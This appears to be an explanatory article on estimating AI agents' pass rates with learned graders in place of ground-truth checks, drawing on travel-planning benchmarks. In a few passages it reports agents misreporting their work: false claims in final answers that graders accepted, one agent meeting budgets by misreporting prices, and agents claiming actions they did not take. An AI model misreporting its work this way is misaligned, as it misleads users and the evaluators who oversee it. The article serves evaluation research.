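# Estimating how often AI agents succeed with learned graders instead of ground-truth checks

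## What is estimated, and why a learned grader is used

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a booking service. The usual measure of an agent's success is its pass rate, the share of its attempts that do what the user asked. For some tasks, a short program can check whether an attempt succeeded. For many others, such as travel planning, nobody can write such a program. Developers then have a second model read the record of each attempt and judge whether it succeeded, and they report the share it passes. This share is an estimate of the true pass rate, and it can be too high or too low depending on which mistakes the second model makes and how often.

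### A request with no answer key

Suppose an employee asks a company's travel assistant to plan a three-day business trip from Shanghai to Beijing by train, with a hotel near the client's office, for no more than 4,000 yuan. There are many trains and hotels to choose from, so hundreds of combinations could satisfy the request. If the developer listed only one as correct, every agent that found a different one would fail. A longer list would soon become outdated because fares and vacancies change, and a plan that costs 3,900 yuan on Monday may cost 4,200 by Thursday. The request also depends partly on taste, since "near" might mean a five-minute walk or twenty minutes by metro, and travellers disagree about whether a dawn departure is worth the saving.

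Ning, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTravel*, met the same obstacles when they trained a travel planner for the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi. Identical queries returned different results as hotels, prices and timetables changed, and the task was open-ended, "without explicit ground truth". *TripTailor* (2025), a benchmark for personalised travel planning, treats the quality of a plan as highly subjective, unlike code, which either compiles or does not.

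Some parts of the question do have factual answers. *Trip+* (2026), a later benchmark, scores whether a plan is workable and meets the user's hard constraints separately from how well it suits the traveller's softer preferences. A rule-based check, meaning code that tests one stated condition, can handle a little of this, such as adding up the prices and comparing the sum with 4,000 yuan. It is harder to code a check for whether the traveller can get from the station to a two o'clock meeting, and harder still to code one for whether this traveller would like the hotel.

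### Runs, checks and graders

A run, often called a "trajectory" by researchers, is one attempt by an agent at one task, including its recorded steps, the tools' responses and the final answer. Because a model's output varies, an agent may plan the Beijing trip well on one run and badly on the next, so developers often repeat each task several times and count successes across all the runs. An agent with a respectable pass rate can still be quite inconsistent. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts, which has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

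The guide also distinguishes what an agent reports from what happened. A flight-booking agent may say at the end of its run that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Querying the database is a ground-truth check, a test that directly determines whether the agent succeeded. Running the software's tests is the equivalent check for a coding agent. An itinerary has no comparable check, so a reviewer has only the document and the tool responses it was based on.

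Even when developers can write a check, it may fail a successful run. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a case from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, in which an agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg". The run failed because the test script accepted only "Huashan Mountain.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Hua.jpg". Two annotators reviewed one agent's runs and found 37 and 35 successes that the scripts had wrongly failed, and no failures that the scripts had wrongly passed. Anthropic reports that a flight-booking test failed its model Claude Opus 4.5 for finding a loophole in the airline's policy, though the loophole served the user better than the expected solution.

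*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem for web agents. Experts judged 1,302 runs by four agents on five benchmarks. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks passed 55.9% of the runs that the experts counted as successful.

Experts could judge every run, and their verdicts, called human labels, serve as the reference throughout this field. But these labels are slow and expensive to collect, and they can be wrong. When Lù and colleagues had a second expert label one agent's runs on one of the benchmarks, the two experts agreed on success in 89.3% of cases.

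A learned grader is a model that reads an agent's run and judges it. Some learned graders are trained specifically for this task. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) distinguishes trained models that assign each run a single number from those that write out their reasoning before stating which of two runs is better. An LLM judge, by contrast, is a general large language model (LLM) without this special training that grades the run using instructions or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

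A grader is called a reward model if developers use its score to train an agent, or built it for that purpose. An LLM judge can therefore also be a reward model. For example, Ning and colleagues gave rubrics to DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, and trained their planner on its verdicts.

Special training can make a large difference, at least with small models. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on partly completed runs, each labelled with an estimate of the agent's eventual score. They compared it with an 8-billion-parameter judge that had no such training by having each pick the best of five runs. The average score over nine kinds of task rose from 52.7 to 61.5 with the trained model's picks and fell slightly, to 52.1, with the untrained judge's. But picking the best of five runs is easier than estimating a pass rate, because a grader that scores every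 run too generously can still rank them correctly.

All this grading happens offline, which here means that developers grade recorded runs, or runs on a fixed set of test queries, after the fact and without live users, using only the record. Other papers use the word differently. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reserves "offline" for tests on cached copies of websites, so an agent working on a live site counts as online even if it is graded later. Ning and colleagues use "offline" for synthetic queries, as opposed to those from real customers.

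### The four outcomes of a verdict

A grader's verdict can be a true pass, a false pass, a true fail or a false fail, depending on whether it matches the run's actual outcome. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and 60 succeed. The grader passes 48 of the 60 successes and 2 of the 40 failures.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 48 (true passes) | 12 (false fails) | 60 |
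| Run failed | 2 (false passes) | 38 (true fails) | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly successful runs that the grader passes, here 48 of 60, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly failed runs that the grader fails, here 38 of 40, or 95%. Precision is the share of the grader's passes that are correct, here 48 of 50, or 96%. The raw pass rate, which is the share of all runs the grader passes before any correction, is 50%, while the true success rate is 60%.

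This grader's estimate is ten points too low because it makes twelve false fails and only two false passes. Its high precision and its agreement with the truth on 86 of 100 runs don't reveal this bias, which depends on the difference between the two error counts. A grader with twelve errors of each kind would agree with the truth on only 76 runs, yet it would report exactly 60%, the true success rate.

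Another drawback of precision is that it changes with the agent's success rate. If the same grader judges 200 runs by a weak agent that succeeds on 20 of them, it passes 16 of the successes (80% sensitivity) and 9 of the 180 failures (95% specificity). Precision falls to 64%. The raw pass rate is 12.5% when the true success rate is 10%, so the grader overstates this agent's success rate, although it understated the strong agent's. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the share of successes in this way, so they are the figures a developer needs from a labelled sample (runs with both a grader verdict and a human label) to correct a raw pass rate.

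Published work uses several names for these quantities. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) calls sensitivity *recall* and counts a successful run as a "positive". *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) reports a false positive rate, which is one minus specificity, and a false negative rate, which is one minus sensitivity.

Where a paper gives only precision and sensitivity, a reader can still work out the direction of the error. The raw pass rate divided by the true one equals sensitivity divided by precision, because both rates count the same true passes. In the table, 0.80 divided by 0.96 is 0.83, the same as 50 divided by 60. Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure because they had in mind selecting good runs for training, where a false pass does the most harm. The most precise LLM judge they tested,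 built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a sensitivity of 83.1%, so it passed about 19% more runs than the experts did. The benchmarks' rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8% and a sensitivity of 55.9%, so they passed about a third fewer runs than the experts. On these tasks, replacing the rule-based checks with a learned grader made the error in the overall count smaller and turned an undercount into an overcount.

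### Where the method comes from

Statisticians and advertisers were averaging a model's predictions in place of real outcomes well before language-model agents existed. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, describe the technique under the name "direct method". A website's log records which advertisement each visitor saw and whether the visitor clicked. It cannot show what would have happened with a different advertisement. To estimate how a new policy for choosing advertisements would do, an analyst first fits a reward model to the log, one that predicts the expected reward for any visitor and any advertisement. The analyst then applies the new policy to the logged visitors and averages the predictions:

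$$\hat{V}_{\mathrm{DM}}^{\pi} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\hat{\varrho}_{\pi(x)}(x)$$

Here *S* is the set of logged visitors, π(*x*) is the advertisement the new policy π would show to visitor *x*, and ϱ̂ is the predicted reward.

The direct method fits the reward model without regard to the new policy, so the model may be accurate for the advertisements the old policy often showed and poor for those the new one would show. Another method, inverse propensity scoring, uses no reward model and instead reweights the logged outcomes by how likely the old policy was to take each action. This removes most of the bias when the analyst knows those likelihoods well, but the estimates vary widely from sample to sample. Dudík and colleagues combined the two methods. On nine public datasets, they found the direct method, with a simple linear reward model, far more biased than either inverse propensity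 scoring or the combination. The direct method is still used because logs often lack the data the alternatives need. *Beyond IPS* (2026) uses it for advertising systems whose logs do not record the likelihoods, and notes that the bias can put competing policies in the wrong order.

Grading an agent's runs with a model follows the same pattern. Predicted success replaces observed success, and the average prediction is the estimate. The agent evaluator has one advantage over the advertising analyst, who has to predict the result of something that never happened. The new agent has already run, so the grader can read its steps and the tool responses. But a grader fitted or tested on one agent's runs may still misjudge another agent's runs.

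The reward models that language-model developers use today have a more recent source, training from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers from a chat model, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, then use its scores to train the chat model. LLM judges appeared when general models became good enough to compare answers without that special training. Lù and colleagues trace them to work from 2023 in which a judge built on GPT-4 agreed more than 80% of the time with human votes on which of two chatbot answers was better.

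Graders that read a web agent's screenshots followed in 2024. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a web agent and a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Booking and Google Flights. Only 22.3% of the tasks had answers stable enough to list in full. The rest were open-ended, had too many correct answers to list, or depended on changing facts such as flight prices. So the team used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, as a grader. They gave it the task, the agent's answer and screenshots from the run, and asked it whether the agent had completed the task.

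On 300 tasks with human labels, GPT-4V's verdicts agreed with the humans' 75.3% of the time when it saw only the last screenshot and 85.3% when it saw all of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.51 to 0.70, about the level the human annotators reached among themselves before they discussed their differences. The estimated pass rate on the same tasks also rose, from 47.7% to 58.3%, entirely because the grader saw more screenshots.

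Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, worked on the same idea at the same time and made the grader their main subject. They tried GPT-4V on its own and a two-stage design in which one model describes the screenshot in words and another reasons about the description. The two-stage design did best in both of their tests. It matched the reference on 82.1% of runs in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, with GPT-4 as the reasoning model, and on 92.9% of runs on Android phones with the open-weight model Mixtral. The WebArena figure is hard to interpret because the reference was the benchmark's handwritten tests, which Lù and colleagues later included among the checks that miss many real successes. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore have been the tests' error rather than the grader's.

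WebVoyager's grader became a common way to evaluate web agents, but it agreed with humans less often on newer agents than first reported. Xue and colleagues ran the same procedure with GPT-4o on more recent agents and found average agreement with humans of 73.9%. They attributed much of the shortfall to false claims in agents' final answers, which the grader accepted. Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft, found that the WebVoyager grader passed 45% of the failed runs in one labelled set and 60% in another. Their own grader cut those rates to 1% and 8%, but it also rejected about a third of the successful runs.

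## Deciding what counts as a successful run

A grader's measured error rates depend on the definition of success as well as on the grader. Suppose annotators pass any itinerary that a traveller could follow, while the grader's instructions also require it to be pleasant. The grader will then appear to make many false fails, even if it reads every run correctly. To avoid this, a developer needs to write down the requirements for passing before grading starts, and give the annotators and the grader the same text.

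### From a request to a list of conditions

The employee who asked for the three-day Beijing trip did not say how near the hotel had to be to the client's office, or whether the 4,000 yuan had to cover meals. A usable pass definition settles such points in advance and names the evidence for each one. For this request it might have five conditions:

| Condition | A run meets it if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
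| Complete | the plan has a train each way and a hotel for both nights | final answer |
| Factual | every train, hotel and price matches a tool response | final answer, tool responses |
| Workable | the traveller has at least 30 minutes to spare at each connection | timetables, map results |
| Affordable | trains and hotel cost at most 4,000 yuan, without meals | prices in tool responses |
| Near the office | the trip from hotel to office takes at most 20 minutes | map results |

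The 30- and 20-minute limits are arbitrary, but if the annotator and the grader both use them, their labels are at least based on the same definition of success.

Real requests need a lot of this interpretation. *ChinaTravel* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected travel requests from Chinese users and translated each requirement into a short program that could check a plan. For 78.4% of the statements in these programs, the translator had to work out a place or category that the user had only implied, compared with 5.4% for *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark with machine-written requests. For example, "local cuisine" means one style of cooking in Shanghai and another in Beijing, and a family whose children cannot eat spicy food should not get a Sichuan restaurant. If the pass definition doesn't include this interpretation, the annotator and the grader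 will each interpret the request separately, and some of their disagreements will be about what the user wanted rather than what the agent did.

### All-or-nothing or partial credit

Xie and colleagues reported both full and partial credit for the same plans, and later work such as *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) still uses their measures. Their benchmark has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. Agents search a fixed database of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. GPT-4-Turbo then converts each written plan into structured data, and scripts check the result against four measures:

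- The delivery rate is the share of runs that produce a plan within 30 steps.
- The commonsense constraint pass rate covers eight conditions that users rarely state. For example, the plan must include somewhere to sleep, use only places in the database and never repeat a restaurant.
- The hard constraint pass rate covers what the user asked for, which can include a budget, room rules, a room type, a cuisine and a means of transport.
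- The final pass rate is the share of all runs that deliver a plan meeting every condition of both kinds.

Each of the two constraint pass rates comes in a "micro" and a "macro" version. The micro rate gives partial credit by counting individual conditions, while the macro rate counts only plans that meet all of them:

$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P}\sum_{c \in C_p} \mathbf{1}[p \text{ meets } c]}{\sum_{p \in P}|C_p|} \qquad \text{macro} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P}\mathbf{1}[p \text{ meets every } c \in C_p]}{|P|}$$

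Here *P* is the set of plans and *C<sub>p</sub>* is the set of conditions that apply to plan *p*.

The share of conditions an agent meets can be much higher than the share of its plans that meet every condition. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo all the information it needed, it met 80.6% of the commonsense conditions, but only 15.2% of its plans met all eight. Its final pass rate was 4.4%. A simple program that minimised cost met 72.0% of the commonsense conditions but produced no acceptable plans. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but this gap can appear with any agent because missing one condition is enough to fail a plan. Partial credit helps a developer see what to fix, but a pass rate should count whole plans because a traveller can't use 80% of an itinerary.

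A developer can also give partial credit for partly meeting a single condition. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 800 travel-planning tasks, gives a plan that overspends by 25% a budget score of 0.37 and one that overspends by 50% a score of 0.14. It uses these scores to diagnose failures, but for the main result, a plan must score exactly 1 on every condition. Lowering that threshold to 0.95 changed the result by at most one task for any of the 15 agents tested.

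Two other features of their design are worth copying. The task alone determines which conditions apply, so an agent can't raise its score by leaving out the hotel to avoid the conditions on it. Every task also comes with a reference answer that meets all the conditions, which proves that they can be met.

### What ChinaTravel and VeriTrip changed

Xie and colleagues could check only a fixed set of requirements. Their scripts could not express "spend at most 1,000 yuan on meals" or "arrive in Shanghai before 6 p.m. on day two", although the plans contained the necessary prices and times. Shao and colleagues replaced the fixed set with a small programming language. A developer can express a new requirement by combining building blocks, such as the cost, type and end time of an activity, without writing a new kind of check.

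They also found a flaw in scoring feasibility and user requirements independently. An agent can meet a budget by misreporting prices. On 300 of their easier requests, one agent built on GPT-4o met all the user's requirements in 70.6% of cases, yet none of its plans was feasible. Shao and colleagues therefore introduced a conditional rate, which credits a plan for meeting the user's requirements only if it first meets every feasibility condition:

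$$\text{C-LPR} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P}\mathbf{1}[p \text{ is feasible}]\cdot\sum_{c \in C_p}\mathbf{1}[p \text{ meets } c]}{\sum_{p \in P}|C_p|}$$

The GPT-4o agent scored zero on this measure. Because of the same problem, the sample definition for the Beijing trip takes prices from the tool responses rather than from the total in the agent's answer.

*VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian et al., 2026) made the factual check stricter. Its agents have to find information in 8,210 web documents, some of them outdated or contradictory. The evaluation splits each plan into small facts, such as a train number, a departure time or a hotel name, and compares each fact with a database that the agent cannot see. It scores factual accuracy separately from constraints and preferences. Scoring them separately revealed that, between simple and complex requests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's factual score rose from 62.8% to 68.6%,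 while the share of its plans that satisfied the user's preferences fell from 64.1% to 50.0%.

Xu and colleagues are lenient on budgets, though. Their check allows 1.5 times the stated limit, so a $2,900 plan passes on a $2,000 budget. Annotators who don't know about this tolerance would fail the same plan, even though a developer may have good reasons for allowing it.

### How conditions multiply

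All-or-nothing pass rates fall quickly as conditions are added. Suppose an agent meets each of ten conditions on 95% of its runs. If its failures are independent, it meets all ten on 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, of runs. If they are not, the rate could be anywhere from 50%, if every failure occurs on a different run, to 95%, if the same runs fail every condition.

An all-conditions pass rate cannot exceed the rate for any single condition on the same runs, because a run that meets all the conditions also meets that one. Readers can use this to check published figures. GPT-4-Turbo met the minimum-stay rules of its chosen hotels on only 29% to 37% of TravelPlanner tasks, depending on difficulty, so its macro rate for commonsense conditions could not exceed 37%. Multiplying its eight separate rates, as if the failures were independent, gives between 8% and 14%. The actual rate was slightly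 higher, at 15.2%, which suggests that its failures tended to occur in the same plans.

The check works only if both rates cover the same runs. Qi and colleagues found that the best agent they tested, GPT-5.6, met travellers' unstated needs on 46.3% of the tasks that involved any. That figure doesn't limit its overall pass rate, because other tasks involved no such needs. The agent satisfied the whole request on 50.7% of all the solvable tasks, so its overall pass rate on those tasks could not be higher than that. It was 46.2%.

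Grading errors accumulate the same way. If ten checks each wrongly fail 2% of good plans, independently of one another, together they reject 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%, of the plans that should pass. False passes become rarer because a plan with two faults passes only if the checks miss both. Adding conditions therefore tends to lower a grader's sensitivity and raise its specificity.

Small errors in each check can produce a much larger error in the overall pass rate. Suppose each of the ten checks also misses 10% of real violations. A condition that the agent meets on 95% of runs will then appear to be met on 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 93.6%, of them, an error of only 1.4 points. But the raw pass rate over all ten conditions will be 0.936<sup>10</sup>, or about 52%, when the true rate is 60%. A developer who has found each check accurate on its own may still have a poor estimate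 of the overall pass rate, and needs human labels for the overall verdict too.

### Outcome or procedure

An agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. An airline's assistant might issue the correct refund without verifying the customer's identity, or change a booking correctly and then misstate the cancellation policy. A developer has to decide whether such runs count as successful.

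The decision can change the pass rate greatly. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested three agents on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations for an airline and an online shop. They took the runs that the benchmark counted as successes and had GPT-5 check each one on six points. Four concerned integrity:

- Policy compliance: the agent's actions followed the company's rules.
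- Policy faithfulness: the agent described those rules correctly.
- Execution consistency: the agent did what it claimed to have done.
- Data faithfulness: the prices, dates and other details it gave matched the tool responses.

The other two criteria were whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes and whether it answered the user's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes failed at least one of the six.

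These figures depend on a learned grader that makes errors, and GPT-5 was also one of the three agents tested. If each of the six checks wrongly failed 2% of clean runs, about 11% of clean successes would look corrupt. That could account for a good part of the lowest figure, but not the whole result. Cao and colleagues also reviewed 131 cases by hand and found faults in the benchmark, including task definitions that left out legitimate solutions.

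The opposite mistake is to fail a run because the agent took an unexpected route, as in Anthropic's example of the loophole in an airline's policy. A sensible compromise is to include a procedural condition only if breaking it would matter to someone even when the outcome is right. Misinforming a customer meets that standard, but searching for hotels before trains does not. A borderline case for itineraries is an agent that states a train's departure time without looking it up and happens to be correct. This run fails under the sample definition, which requires every fact to match a tool response, but would pass under a definition based only on outcomes.

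### Requests that cannot be met

If the employee had allowed 400 yuan for the Beijing trip, the right response might have been to explain that no such trip exists. Xie and colleagues, Shao and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by making sure that each request had at least one solution. Developers who grade real requests cannot assume a solution exists, and *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) reports that agents frequently ignore signs that a task is impossible.

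Counting any refusal as a pass would reward an agent for giving up. In *OmniSmartHome* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control household devices, an LLM judge passes the response to an impossible request only if the agent clearly says it cannot carry out the request, gives the right reason, does not claim to have done any of it, and makes no factual claim that conflicts with the tool results. Qi and colleagues also require a refusal to identify the correct cause, but they check this without an LLM judge. Of their 800 tasks, 267 are provably impossible because a named place does not exist, no flight serves a required leg, or the budget is too low.

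*Trip+* adds a clarifying question as a third type of correct response, for requests that are contradictory or lack necessary information. It first checks whether the agent chose the right type of response, and scores the itinerary only if the right response was a plan and the agent produced one.

Developers should report pass rates for possible and impossible tasks separately, because they test different skills. GPT-5.6 passed 97.0% of the impossible tasks in TREK and 46.2% of the possible ones, which would give a combined pass rate of 63% over all 800. Amazon's Nova-Pro produced no fully correct plans, but it handled 59.9% of the impossible tasks correctly, so its combined pass rate would have been 20%. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with maps and routes, found a similar gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was 97.1% consistent in judging whether a trip was feasible, but scored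 only around 19% to 21% on most measures of the route itself.

### Feasible plans and good plans

Careful people could agree on whether a run met the conditions discussed so far. Judging whether a plan is good is harder, and users often give the grader little information. Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied more than 300,000 requests to a planning service run by the travel company Trip.com in *TripScore*. Only 22.4% of users ticked options in a detailed list of constraints, while 39.3% gave just destinations and a duration, and 38.3% wrote a request in their own words.

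Their scoring system handles feasibility and quality in two stages. The first is a gate. A plan with a format fault, which includes invented hotels and wrong departure times, scores −3. A plan with sound format but a commonsense fault, such as visiting a museum when it is closed, scores 0. Only a plan with neither fault gets a quality score:

$$R = 2 + \bar{S}_{\text{soft}} + w\,\bar{S}_{\text{pref}}$$

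Both averages run from 0 to 1. The first covers seven general qualities, such as a reasonable pace and attractions that are close together, and the second covers the user's preferences. Rules score most items, and an LLM scores the few that require judgement, such as whether the plan includes famous landmarks. Because a feasible plan always gets at least 2, an infeasible plan can never outscore it by being attractive.

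To set the weights, Qu and colleagues recruited 203 professional travel planners to compare 1,468 pairs of plans, all of which had passed the gate. Three planners judged each pair independently, choosing the better plan or answering that neither was satisfactory. Any two planners judging the same pair gave the same answer 71.69% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 59.00% of pairs. The best-fitting value of *w* was 1.4 for requests in the user's own words and only 0.1 for the minimal requests, to which the researchers had attached preferences at random.

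They then compared the resulting score with LLM judges on pairs where a majority of experts had picked a winner. Random guessing would be right on 50% of these pairs.

| Method | Agreement with the expert majority |
|---|---|
| TripScore, with four different LLMs | 56.5–61.2% |
| LLM judge comparing the two plans, five models | 54.5–60.1% |
| LLM judge scoring each plan separately, ties counted as errors | 43.2–51.6% |
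| The same, ties left out | 54.6–62.0% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that their score surpasses the LLM judges, but the margin is thin. When both use Gemini 3.1 Pro, their score agrees with the experts on 61.2% of pairs, and the judge that compares plans directly agrees on 60.1%. Their 95% confidence interval for the score's accuracy runs from about 53% to 67%. They also estimate that the score reaches 82% of the maximum accuracy that human disagreement allows, but a coin toss would reach 66% by the same formula.

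The score does better at comparing whole systems. Qu and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with four versions of a smaller model, using only feasible plans and unanimous expert verdicts. On the minimal requests, the experts preferred GPT-5.4's plans 70% of the time against the untrained version and 48% against the best-trained one. The corresponding rates from the score were 73% and 46%, and it ranked the two intermediate versions in the same order as the experts did.

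These results are a good reason to measure feasibility and preference separately. It is reasonably clear whether a plan passes the gate, so a developer can report the share that pass. On the minimal requests, about 76% of GPT-5.4's plans passed. Quality is much less clear, because professionals who know the destination often disagree about it. If a pass required an expert's approval, many verdicts would depend on which expert labelled the plan. For quality, a developer can report how often people prefer the agent's plans to another agent's, as Qu and colleagues did.

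Neither figure predicts whether users will accept a plan. About 80% of the best-trained small model's plans passed the feasibility gate on the minimal requests, but when Trip.com deployed the model, users accepted only 16.1% of its itineraries. The requests were different, though, and users may turn down a workable plan for many reasons.

### When more than one verdict is correct

Even with a fixed definition of a pass, some runs will have two reasonable verdicts. The hotel may be 19 minutes from the office on one map and 22 on another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a grading task indeterminate when an item can have more than one correct rating. Evaluators usually make each annotator choose one answer, combine the answers into one label per item, and measure how often the grader matches that label. This hides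 whether an annotator was sure or found more than one answer reasonable.

Requiring a pass-or-fail verdict on every run can also distort the estimated pass rate. Suppose that of 100 itineraries, 50 clearly pass, 20 clearly fail, and 30 could reasonably get either verdict. Annotators might pass 20 of the 30 ambiguous itineraries, for a pass rate of 70%. A grader that fails most ambiguous itineraries might pass only 5 of them, for a pass rate of 55%. The two estimates differ by 15 points even though every verdict is reasonable.

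Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by having five commercial models judge whether online comments were toxic. The judge that looked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for comments that could reasonably be rated either way. This happened because people and models settled doubtful cases differently when they had to pick one answer. The effect may well be larger or smaller for itineraries.

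One remedy is to let annotators and graders select every verdict they consider reasonable. When there are only two verdicts, adding a "maybe" option is equivalent, as long as the instructions reserve it for cases where both pass and fail are defensible. In the example, the developer would then report that 50% of the plans clearly pass and another 30% are open to dispute, so the pass rate is between 50% and 80%. If that range is too wide to be useful, the developer can examine the disputed plans to find which conditions need a clearer definition.

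## Choosing the grader and what it is shown

Once the pass definition is written, a developer can choose a grader to apply it and decide which parts of each run the grader will read. These choices are separate, because the same language model can grade a run from the agent's final reply alone or from every step and tool response, and its verdicts may differ greatly between the two.

### Reward models trained on labelled runs

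To train a reward model, a developer needs many runs with known outcomes. Xia and colleagues generated theirs automatically for their reward model, AgentRM. They used three simulated environments (online shopping, household chores and science experiments) that return a score at the end of each run. Their method is a tree search:

1. An agent starts a task, and each situation it reaches becomes a node in the tree.
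2. The search picks a promising node, favouring those with high scores so far and those it has rarely visited.
3. The agent samples several possible next actions from that node.
4. From each resulting situation, the agent plays the task through to the end several times. The average final score becomes that situation's value.
5. The search uses the new values to update the averages for earlier steps, then picks another node.

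Xia and colleagues discarded the situations that the search had rarely visited and trained a language model to predict the values of the rest. They gave the model an extra output layer that returns a number instead of text, and minimised the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\hat{V}(s_t) - V(s_t)\right)^2$$

Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is a run up to step *t*, *V* is its value from the tree search, and *V̂* is the model's prediction.

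AgentRM predicts a run's final score rather than giving a pass-or-fail verdict. In most of the test environments, that score measures how much of the task the agent completed, so the average prediction would estimate average progress. To estimate a pass rate, a developer would have to train the model on pass-or-fail outcomes, or choose a score above which a run counts as a success and check that cut-off against human labels.

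The trained model was useful on some tasks it had never seen. When it picked the best of five runs in BabyAI, a game about following instructions, the average score was 70.6, compared with 52.1 for a single run. On a set of formal planning puzzles, however, its picks scored 33.3, below the single run's 37.7. The main obstacle for travel planning is that the tree search needs an environment that scores each run, and no environment can score an itinerary. The developer would need human labels or another grader's verdicts, which would include that grader's errors.

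Coding agents do have such a source of labels, because developers can run tests on the code. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model on coding runs and used test results as the labels. The model reads a whole run and answers YES or NO, and the score comes from the probabilities it gives to the two answers:

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{YES}}}{p_{\text{YES}} + p_{\text{NO}}}$$

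In one study, two early versions of a grader were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts. One raised a coding agent's success rate by 4.7 percentage points and the other by 4.5. But the first was better at telling successes from failures in general. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the second.

The first version was also better calibrated, meaning its scores were closer to the actual chances of success. To measure this, Shum and colleagues grouped runs by score, compared each group's average score with the share of its runs that succeeded, and averaged the gaps. This average, called the expected calibration error, was 0.077 for the first version and 0.210 for the second.

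The calibration error matters for pass rates because the average score can be off by at most that much, and by less when overestimates in one group of runs cancel underestimates in another. On the runs that Shum and colleagues used, the first version's average score was therefore within 7.7 points of the true success rate, while the second's could have been off by as much as 21. A best-of-several test would not have shown this difference. Increasing the training data from 500 runs to 100,000 reduced the calibration error from 0.481 to 0.067.

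### Prompted judges and graded scores

An LLM judge needs no training runs, and if the pass definition changes, the developer only has to edit the prompt. If the prompt asks for reasons before the verdict, those reasons can also show that a condition is ambiguous.

Lù and colleagues compared 12 such judges on their web runs, and none was the best on all five benchmarks. The least precise judge rated each run from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as a success. Its precision was 52.5% and its sensitivity was 82.4%, so it passed about 57% more runs than the experts did. A stricter cut-off would have passed fewer runs, but the developer would need human labels to know where to set it.

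A judge that rates runs on a short scale also gives many of them the same score. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, get a finer score from the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible rating. If it gives a 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5, an ordinary judge reports 4, while their verifier reports 4.4. They also split the question into several criteria, repeat the grading and average the results:

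$$R = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(\sum_{v} v\,p_{ij}(v)\right)\right]$$

Here *C* is the number of criteria and *K* is the number of repeats. When the model grades the run on criterion *i* for the *j*th time, it gives probability *p<sub>ij</sub>*(*v*) to the rating *v*.

Kwok and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by measuring how often a successful run outscored a failed run at the same task. An ordinary judge gave the two runs equal scores in 26.7% of comparisons, while the verifier produced no ties. The verifier ranked 74.7% of pairs correctly with one grading and 77.5% with sixteen. It ranked between 75.2% and 76.4% correctly when it graded on only one of three criteria (the task's requirements, the output format or signs of errors), and 78.3% when the three were combined.

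A grader that produces fewer ties can make more mistakes. For one database task, Kwok and colleagues had each grader compare the same pair of runs, one successful and one failed, 100 times. The ordinary judge tied them 88 times and preferred the successful run the other 12 times. The verifier, using 20 rating levels, preferred the successful run 77 times and the failed one 23 times.

This helps in choosing between runs, but a pass rate requires a verdict on each run by itself. The verifier's prompt shows two runs side by side, and most of the tests concern ranking. There is some evidence that the method also improves absolute scores, since on videos of robots it reduced one reward model's average error against human ratings from 1.11 to 0.72. To estimate a pass rate with it, a developer would still have to choose a cut-off or check the calibration, and would need either a model whose probabilities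 are available or the two-stage workaround that Kwok and colleagues offer for other models.

### Graders that gather or reconstruct evidence

Sometimes the record of a run does not contain the evidence that a grader needs. If a user asks a phone agent to take two photos, the last screenshot may show only the camera, so even a careful person could not tell whether both photos exist. *PRORE* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by giving the grader access to the phone. After the agent finishes, a general model works out what should now be true and writes a short checking task, such as finding the new photos in the gallery. A second agent carries out that task and summarises the original run and its own findings as short claims. The general model then compares the claims and decides whether the original agent succeeded.

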